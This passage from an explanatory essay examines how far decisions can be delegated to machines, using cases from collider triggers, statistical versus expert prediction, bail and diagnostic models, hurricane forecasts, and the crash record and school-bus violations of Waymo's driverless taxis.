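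Known particles allow a cleverer check of the trigger. A Z boson sometimes decays into two muons, either of which can be enough to save the event. Physicists take events saved because of one muon and count how often the trigger also picked up the other. This measures how reliably the trigger detects muons, but only in events that CMS recorded.

A timing fault that was worst in 2017 shows why that condition matters. Signals from the electromagnetic calorimeter, which measures electrons and photons, were slightly mistimed, so the first level sometimes assigned them to the previous crossing. CMS does not read out two crossings in a row, so it read out the wrong one and lost the right one, as *Performance of the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter in pp collisions* (2024) explains. Muon signals sometimes arrived in the wrong crossing too. The usual check could not reveal these losses because in most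 cases CMS had no record of the events, as *Performance of the CMS muon trigger system in proton-proton collisions* (2021) notes.

Physicists could work out how often the fault occurred from rare events that escaped it. After accepting any event, the first level ignores the next two crossings. If it had accepted an unrelated event three crossings before the right one, it ignored the premature signal and could still record the right crossing. The losses were small, but finding them took detailed knowledge of the machine. For a study of Z bosons, *Luminosity determination using Z boson production at the CMS experiment* (2023) gives a correction of 0.6% for the muon trigger and 0.05–0.2% for the calorimeter in normal 2017 data.

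### Detectors that retune themselves

A fixed threshold catches fewer events as the beam weakens, which wastes capacity. Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, tested software that adjusts the thresholds itself. After each batch of events, it compares the rate of accepted events with a target of 100,000 a second. If the rate is too low, it relaxes the threshold for the next batch.

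In simulation, this method kept up to 70% more of the wanted events than fixed thresholds did. When the team replayed real CMS data from 2016, with simulated signals standing in for the wanted events, the gain was up to 25%. CMS already changes its prescales as the beam weakens, so the improvement over actual practice may be smaller.

A more advanced version adjusts several thresholds at once to minimise a cost. In the simplest case the cost is:

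C = |r − r_target| / σ_r + (1 − ε) / σ_ε

Here r is the rate of accepted events and ε is the share of wanted events that the trigger catches. The two σ values set the tolerance for each kind of error. Emami and colleagues set them at 4,000 events a second and 0.05, so missing the target rate by 4,000 events a second is penalized as much as losing 5% of the wanted events. Another version reserves half the capacity for anomaly detection. People still choose the goal and the trade-offs, but they leave part of the rule to the machine, which changes thresholds without a physicist approving each one.

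Several of the same researchers have also trained software to adjust the thresholds by trial and error. In *Learning to Trigger*, a 2026 conference paper, Ding, Emami and colleagues treat each adjustment as one move in a long sequence. The paper reports that, on recorded CMS data, the rate stayed within its tolerance for 56% more time than with the baseline methods for an energy-based rule, and 28% more for an anomaly-based one. The survey of reinforcement learning points out a difficulty for software that learns from past trigger decisions. The records contain only events that the old trigger accepted, so the software has to correct for the missing ones before it can evaluate a looser threshold.

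Miller, who worked on both projects, also wants to let software adjust detector voltages and calibrations. The ATLAS essay warns that a runaway feedback loop or a misread pattern could lose a Nobel-worthy discovery or even damage the detector. Miller's group is therefore testing the software on digital twins (detailed simulations of the experiments) and plans to build a prototype before anyone deploys it more widely.

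If part of the calorimeter became noisy, the rate of accepted events would jump. With fixed thresholds, staff would see the jump and investigate. Software that adjusts its own thresholds would raise them until the rate looked normal again, losing good events and hiding the fault.

Miller told Symmetry that another worry is an algorithm "getting it right for reasons you don't know". When it starts to go wrong, nobody can say why. Miller wants physicists to be able to understand why a self-driving trigger makes its decisions. Emami and colleagues leave for later work the practical problems of how people should step in and how to keep track of the settings. Keeping track of the settings matters because physicists cannot interpret a set of events properly without knowing which rule selected them.

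### How far the example carries

The collider is a very strong case for delegating decisions to machines. A person who spent ten seconds on each crossing would need almost 13 years, without a break, to review one second of crossings. Physicists would miss nearly all the rare events if they ran the collider slowly enough for people to keep up, or if they sampled crossings at random. To record those events, they have to let machines choose which data to keep.

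But the case is easy partly because so little can go wrong for anyone else. A discarded event has no complaint to make, and it is also replaceable. Physicists draw conclusions from large numbers of similar events, so if a bad rule discards some of them, a better rule can catch more of the same kind next year. A refused borrower like OQ is not replaceable in this way, and approving someone similar next year would do nothing for her. (Damage to a detector would be a real loss too, which is a reason to be more careful about software that controls voltages than about software that selects events.)

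The people who write the collider's rules are also those most directly harmed by bad ones. A group that thinks a threshold is too high can see the rule, argue with colleagues and get it changed. OQ, by contrast, had no part in writing SCHUFA's rule and could not find out what it was.

Zero-bias sampling is also harder to copy than it looks. A lender that refuses everyone with a low score never learns which of them would have repaid, just as CMS never learns what was in most of the events it discarded. CMS gives up almost nothing by recording a random sample, but the lender would have to lend to some applicants regardless of their scores, and some of them would end up with debts they could not repay.

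## Do machines decide more accurately than people?

Nobody could sort the collider's 40 million crossings a second by hand, so there is no human alternative to the trigger. But people can decide on loans, bail and diagnoses, and always have. Using a machine for these decisions therefore needs a better justification than speed, and the usual one is that machines make fewer mistakes. Psychologists were testing that claim long before machine learning was common. They gave a person and a formula facts about the same cases and checked which predicted better.

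### Clinical and statistical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend on parole and which students would get good grades. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines clinical prediction as prediction that relies on informal human judgement, sometimes after a discussion with colleagues. Statistical or "mechanical" prediction puts the facts through a fixed procedure, such as an equation. In almost every study Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the experts. About ten years later he knew of only one clear exception, which another psychologist soon disputed.

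In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that even crude formulas beat experts. Statisticians normally use regression to calculate, from past cases, how much weight each fact should get. Dawes called a formula "improper" if its weights were set another way, such as by intuition, at random, or by giving every fact the same weight.

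One test used 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers had rated them a few years after admission. The formulas predicted those ratings from three facts in each application: a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was. A correlation of 0 would mean that a method's predictions were unrelated to the ratings, and 1 would mean a perfect match.

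| Method | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Regression, tested on students not used to fit it | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students, because its rating scale changed slightly from year to year. But equal weights also beat the average human judge in the four other comparisons that Dawes listed. In a separate study, 43 loan officers tried to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they were right about 74% of the firms. Sorting the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80% right, and only nine officers did better.

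None of these formulas predicted students' careers well. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so equal weights explained about 23% of the variation in the Oregon ratings. A dean who saw similar figures told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the rest was predictable.

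*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest summary of this research, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than people on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The two often performed about equally, in which case the formula is still preferable if it costs less than an expert's time.

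### Why simple formulas win

A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, and people do not. Suppose an admissions officer follows a good rule, but mood, tiredness and the previous applicant add random variation to each verdict. If that variation has nothing to do with the rule or the outcome, the officer's accuracy is:

r_person = r_rule × √(V_rule / (V_rule + V_noise))

Here r is the correlation with the outcome and V is the variance, a measure of spread. If the rule alone has a correlation of 0.5, and the noise has the same variance as the rule's verdicts, the officer's correlation falls to 0.5 × √½, or about 0.35. Because of this noise, an expert can know exactly which factors matter and still predict less accurately than a formula.

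Psychologists tested this idea by building a model of each expert's decisions and using it in place of the expert. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychosis from neurosis, and in 26 cases the model did better than the psychologist it copied. Dawes and a colleague then tried models with weights picked at random, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against. These did about as well on average as the models of the experts, even though those models had seemed to capture the experts' wisdom and leave out the noise.

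The exact weights matter less than one might expect because different weights often produce similar rankings. If X and Y are unrelated facts measured on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. However, better weights help when there is enough data to calculate them. With 861 psychiatric patients, for example, regression reached 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

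The formulas still depended on people. Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing which facts to look at and bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, recorded particular features and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

### When people win

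Meehl also described a situation in which a person should beat the formula. An equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone would drop the equation, because the injury settles the matter by itself and is too rare for the equation to include.

People can notice unusual facts that a formula leaves out, but this advantage is probably smaller than it sounds. Experts may see exceptions where there are none, a problem that matters most when they can override a machine. Meeting someone face to face doesn't reliably help either. Grove and colleagues found that clinical predictions did worse relative to mechanical ones when the evidence included interviews. Current AI systems can also read a whole case file, so they may catch an unusual fact that a formula with three inputs would miss, provided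 it is in the file.

### Bail decisions in New York

Judges in the United States decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. At the time of the best-known study of these decisions, New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The decision therefore depended on a prediction, which software can also attempt.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; final version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of more than 750,000 New York City court cases from between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on some of the cases and tested it on others. The model used the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record, but not race. Judges had released about three-quarters of the defendants, and roughly 15% of those released missed a court date.

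In a simulation, following the model instead of the judges reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

These estimates have what economists call the selective labels problem. The records show how released defendants behaved, but not what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had let them go. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 people, releases 800 and jails 200. Of the 800, 120 miss a court date. A model would also jail 200, but it would replace 100 of the people the judge jailed with 100 the judge released. The records show that 50 of the people it would newly jail missed court, but not how many of the people it would newly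 release would have done so.

If the jailed defendants the model would release look low-risk on paper, the analyst might assume that 10% of them would miss court. The total who miss court would then fall by one-third, to 120 − 50 + 10 = 80. But the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat to leave the country. If 50% of them would miss court, the total stays at 120, and if 60% would, it rises to 130, which is worse than the judge's result.

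Kleinberg and colleagues removed some of this guesswork by using the differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of them miss court. A stricter judge with similar defendants releases 800, and 120 miss court. The model then picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail, and 55 of those 100 had missed court. That leaves 800 released and 95 who missed court, compared with the stricter judge's 120. Every outcome in this comparison is on record. The method works as long as both judges see a similar mix of defendants, which was roughly true in New York because of how courts assigned cases.

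The model did better than the stricter judges in this test. But the test can only evaluate jailing more people, not releasing people whom even lenient judges jailed. The headline figures involve both, so they partly depend on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done. They also come from a simulation in which courts follow the model completely, which no court tried.

The team found similar results in national data. It also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges seem to treat "noise" as useful information. This resembles what Dawes found with clinicians decades earlier.

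Later research supports a more modest version of the claim. In 2024 the economist Ashesh Rambachan, using weaker assumptions about jailed defendants, estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. His estimate does not show that most judges were worse than software.

Commercial software is not always much more accurate than people, either. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to predict reoffending. It was right 65% of the time. Untrained people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, were right 67% of the time when the researchers pooled their answers. These people were told after each guess whether it was correct. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, and when Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment without it in 2020, people did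 worse than the software.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic AI system called MAI-DxO, along with the announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

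Microsoft's test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) explains that the doctor or AI starts with little information and must ask questions and order tests, each with an estimated price, before committing to a diagnosis. Scorers then compare that diagnosis with the published answer. In MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, debating what to ask and what the answers mean.

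In Microsoft's 2025 version, the 21 physicians scored 20% and the AI scored 85.5%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) reasonably complained in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had worked without textbooks, colleagues or other normal resources. In the 2026 study, physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to the Korean journalist Park (2026) in *의사보다 낫네*. The restriction had therefore made doctors look considerably worse than they were, but access to these materials closed less than a quarter of the gap with the AI.

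However, Sizov (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the physicians worked alone and that none were specialists. In a real hospital, a case hard enough for the journal would usually go to a specialist or a team. Sizov also reports that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel arrangement added a further gain. This suggests the scores will probably keep rising as the models improve.

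The test is still very different from clinical practice. A simulated patient doesn't forget symptoms, refuse a scan or get worse while waiting for a result. The journal also selects cases because they are instructive, whereas most people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing rare. An AI that is excellent at diagnostic puzzles might order too many tests for ordinary patients, although its lower estimated testing costs are evidence against this. The emergency cases are closer to everyday work, and the AI's lead on them was smaller, at 33 percentage points instead of 47.

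EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged to study how the system performs with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a separate study in *Science* that included real emergency department cases. OpenAI's o1, a much older model than today's best, consistently outperformed physicians. The summary still recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. That is sensible for treatment decisions, but it is getting hard to argue that doctors working alone are better at diagnosis.

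### Hurricane tracks

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner comparison between people and machines because forecasters can observe where a storm went regardless of the prediction. This avoids the problem of selective labels, and forecasters can measure the error in nautical miles.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September, Google DeepMind's AI model had predicted storm tracks in the 2026 season better than every other publicly available model. The model also beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30% five days ahead. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the improvement gives up to an extra day of warning.

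Conventional models initially showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the hurricane came ashore near Destin in early October (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm proves little, but this result fits the season's averages. The success does not extend to AI in general. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes large differences between rival AI models.

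The Hurricane Center's forecasters have used DeepMind's model since 2025, so the official forecast draws partly on it. On average, the human contribution seems to have made the track forecast less accurate. People have kept issuing the forecasts, and there are good reasons for this. A forecaster also has to explain the danger, and a model with a good record could still fail badly on an unusual storm.

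A model that predicts a storm's likely track more accurately also leaves the hardest decision to local officials, who must decide whether to order an evacuation. Evacuating can itself kill people, for example when hospitals move frail patients, so officials still have to judge how many needless evacuations they would accept to save one life.

### From accuracy to authority

A machine that predicts better than people should not necessarily make the decision, because the quantity it predicts is often a proxy, meaning a convenient stand-in for what people care about. The bail data, for instance, record a missed court date in the same way whether the defendant fled the state or could not find a babysitter.

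The clearest example is a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. More data or a better algorithm would only have improved the program's cost predictions.

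Choosing the right goal is a job for people, and they can do it well if they separate it from the technical questions. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use, in which each side argued for particular bullets. Two researchers instead asked policymakers which qualities mattered, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each quality should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause injury than the standard one, and the city council accepted it.

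Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose human officials are right in 90% of cases for everyone, while a machine is right in 95% of cases for nine-tenths of the population and 70% for the rest. The machine's average is higher, at 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%, but it makes three times as many mistakes about the smaller group as the officials do. Evaluators therefore have to check each group separately. Such harm is not inevitable, since Kleinberg and colleagues found that their bail model could reduce both missed court dates and racial disparities.

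Performance may also drop when conditions change. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The system missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and did much worse overall than its developer had reported based on results from elsewhere.

A model also repeats its mistakes wherever people use it. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. If all five rely on the same score, as German lenders might rely on SCHUFA's, the chance is one in 20. Human loan officers share prejudices, so their mistakes are never fully independent, but someone in OQ's position would still have more reason to try another bank if loan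 officers made the decisions.

Defenders of machines reply that human judgement has all these faults too. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the bail study, describes US criminal justice as inconsistent, mistaken in its predictions and unequal in its effects. Judges differ widely in how they treat similar defendants, and the same judge may treat similar cases differently from day to day. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases. Executives expected any two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, which the company had never noticed.

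I'd be wrong to treat this as a full answer to the objections, since an unfair judge does not make an unfair model acceptable.

A machine's error rate means little until someone has measured the human error rate on the same cases. Software is easier to test than people are. An auditor with access can run it twice on the same loan application, changing only the applicant's postcode, and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, who will remember the first application.

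Organisations can measure their experts' accuracy far more than most do. Dawes suggested that clinical psychologists write down predictions about their own patients in advance, so that they could not revise them in hindsight. Such records would show how often the experts were right, and organisations could also use the same cases to compare the experts directly with a formula.

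## How safe are self-driving cars when no human is at the wheel?

Driverless taxis already make life-and-death decisions on public roads, whereas courts have never let the New York model decide bail and Microsoft's diagnostic system treated simulated patients. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. On city streets, its cars injure people far less often than human drivers do. But they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which crash statistics don't include unless the car hits someone.

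### How the car decides

The software in a driverless taxi reassesses the street and replans the car's path many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street, and the software turns their readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. It also matches the scene to a detailed map the company made in advance. Then it estimates what each object might do over the next few seconds. A cyclist approaching a parked van, for example, might stop behind it or swing out around it. The software scores possible paths for the car on safety, legality, comfort and progress, and the car follows the best one until the next update.

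No person could approve each of these choices. At 35 mph a car travels about 51 feet a second, so it would go more than 100 feet if a remote worker took two seconds to approve a swerve. To keep up, the worker would have to watch one car continuously, which amounts to driving it over a video link.

Waymo's remote staff have a narrower job. When the software cannot interpret a scene, it can send them a question, and they reply with information or advice. Passing a hard case to a person in this way is called deferral. The staff can also call the emergency services or direct a stopped car to the kerb, but they do not steer or brake in traffic.

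Self-driving cars can rely on remote human help only while hard cases are rare. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some still sent requests for confirmation to human staff. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo then changed the software so that cars would handle more of these cases without help.

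### The crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages, and include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate |
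|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |

Junctions account for the largest part of the difference in injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. The percentage reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48% (88 against 169). Many of these presumably involve another driver hitting a Waymo from behind, which the software can do little to prevent.

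The comparison depends on the accuracy of the human benchmark, which Waymo's analysts build from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, which the comparison does not cover. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the analysts also weight each district by how much Waymo drives there.

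People fail to report many crashes, while driverless operators must report even minor ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. To correct for this, the analysts raise the human injury-crash rate from about 2.56 to 3.77, in effect dividing it by 0.68. Waymo's rate is still 74% lower than the uncorrected human rate. The analysts make no such correction for serious or airbag crashes.

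The human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's figures count its own vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Nationally, there are about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

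Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The benchmark for human drivers varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Anyone who suspects the San Francisco benchmark is too high can use the Los Angeles figure as a more cautious estimate.

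An earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It also found significantly lower rates for all three outcomes. They divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo was significantly worse.

### Could it be luck?

Suppose Waymo's cars really had serious crashes at the human rate, and that the crashes happened independently. The number of crashes would then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

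P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Here λ is the expected number, 58, and k is the number that happen. Adding the probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives about 2 × 10⁻²¹, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is uncertain because the count is only three, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even 8.8 is 85% below the benchmark, so the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo to be no safer than people. The count could also rise a little, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report. But nine serious crashes instead of three would still be 84% below the benchmark.

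Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of their death rate with that of human drivers. The recent US rate is roughly 1.1 to 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At 1.1, human drivers would have about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly, there would still be a 5% chance (e⁻³) of no deaths over that distance. If they were half as deadly, there would be a 19% chance of three or more. The national rate also includes rural highways, which are deadlier than city streets, so a fair comparison would use a lower human rate and probably require even more miles.

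Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo does not yet publish a separate death rate because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

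### What the critics say

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo replies that it uses crash reports it must by law send to NHTSA, and that it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. This is a good reply about the crash data, but the mileage data comes only from Waymo.

Insurance claims offer a partial check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over about 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving recent models, which tend to have better safety features, so newer cars explain only a small part of the gap.

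An independent 2024 study in *Nature Communications* gave more mixed results. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida matched crashes of automated vehicles with similar crashes of human-driven ones. Automation seemed safer in most conditions, but riskier at dawn or dusk and when turning. The study included older prototypes and had no mileage data for either group, so it is weaker evidence about today's Waymo cars than the company's own figures.

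The comparison may also favor Waymo because its taxis have no driver to injure and sometimes travel empty. But crashes severe enough to set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and an airbag fires whether or not anyone is in the seat. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a sober and attentive driver who switches to a Waymo gains less safety than the headline figure suggests. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

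The figures also cover only mapped areas, mostly in warm cities with little snow. Waymo's benchmark comes from the same places, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how safe the cars would be in a Minneapolis blizzard.

It also isn't evidence about freeways. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In May 2026 some of its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway trips in several cities and later issued a recall, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

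ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and said there had been no collisions or injuries. That may not reassure construction workers, since a crash rate reflects the danger only after a car hits someone.

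San Francisco's fire department also complained in 2023 that driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise were getting in the way of its crews. If a Waymo taxi delayed an ambulance and the patient died, Waymo's data would not include the death, although it would include a crash in which another car hit a stationary taxi.

Waymo's record also tells us little about other companies. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Tesla started its service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car, and asked NHTSA to keep the descriptions of its crashes confidential. (The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian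 in 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel, so it belongs to a different comparison.)

RAND modelled when to introduce self-driving cars and found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting for much safer ones, because people go on crashing in the meantime. This finding weakens the argument some people make for waiting until the technology is nearly perfect. It supports expanding Waymo's city service, but not keeping the cars on freeways while they drive into construction zones, because evidence of a benefit is missing there.

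### The school buses

When a US school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must stop, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down the other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that Waymo's cars had probably done the same thing before, because they were covering about two million miles a week.

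The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations that autumn. In one, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on too early. It finished updating the fleet on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than people.

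The district was not convinced. According to The Robot Report, five of the district's 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

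More violations followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January and 25 March 2026. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If that is right, a later update may have fixed the problem that the first one did not. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a ticket. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was inadequate, and it has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

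The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has confirmed the substance of several news reports that a human assistant wrongly cleared a Waymo to pass a bus. Its preliminary account of 12 January, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that met a bus coming the other way at about 7:55 a.m. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

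The assistant had answered a factual question and had not ordered the car to move. In practice, though, the answer determined what the car did, much as SCHUFA's score determined the outcome of OQ's loan application. The software had correctly stopped the car and presumably should have kept it there. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered incorrectly. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

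Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. Surveys of bus drivers suggest that Americans do this tens of millions of times a year. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so even 19 violations in a few months could be a lower rate than that of human drivers, but nobody can tell without comparable counts for both.

But human errors are more scattered than software errors. Austin's school police said that 98% of drivers who received one ticket for passing a bus never received a second. A ticket changes one driver's behaviour, whereas a fault in Waymo's software affects every car that runs it. If the software mishandles a particular street layout, each passing car may repeat the mistake in front of the same children every morning. Both of Waymo's November recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for police directing traffic by hand, covered its entire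 fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

The shared software is also the best argument for self-driving cars, because a good fix reaches every car within days and new cars come with it. But Waymo announced that it had solved the problem before it had evidence that the fix worked. It would have been better to keep the cars away from school buses at the relevant hours, as the district asked, until a few months of records showed that the update had worked. The taxi service would have been worse for an hour or two on school days.

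### Who chooses the car's trade-offs?

In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo argued that braking had made the impact much less severe. NHTSA is also examining how the company intends its cars to behave around schools when children are arriving or leaving.

That behaviour reflects a trade-off made long before the child stepped out. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph over 200 metres adds about 12 seconds to a trip. Over a million trips, that adds up to about 3,300 hours of passengers' time, but the cars would hit fewer children and hit them less hard. Engineers have to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, whether they write the rule themselves or let the software learn it from examples of driving.

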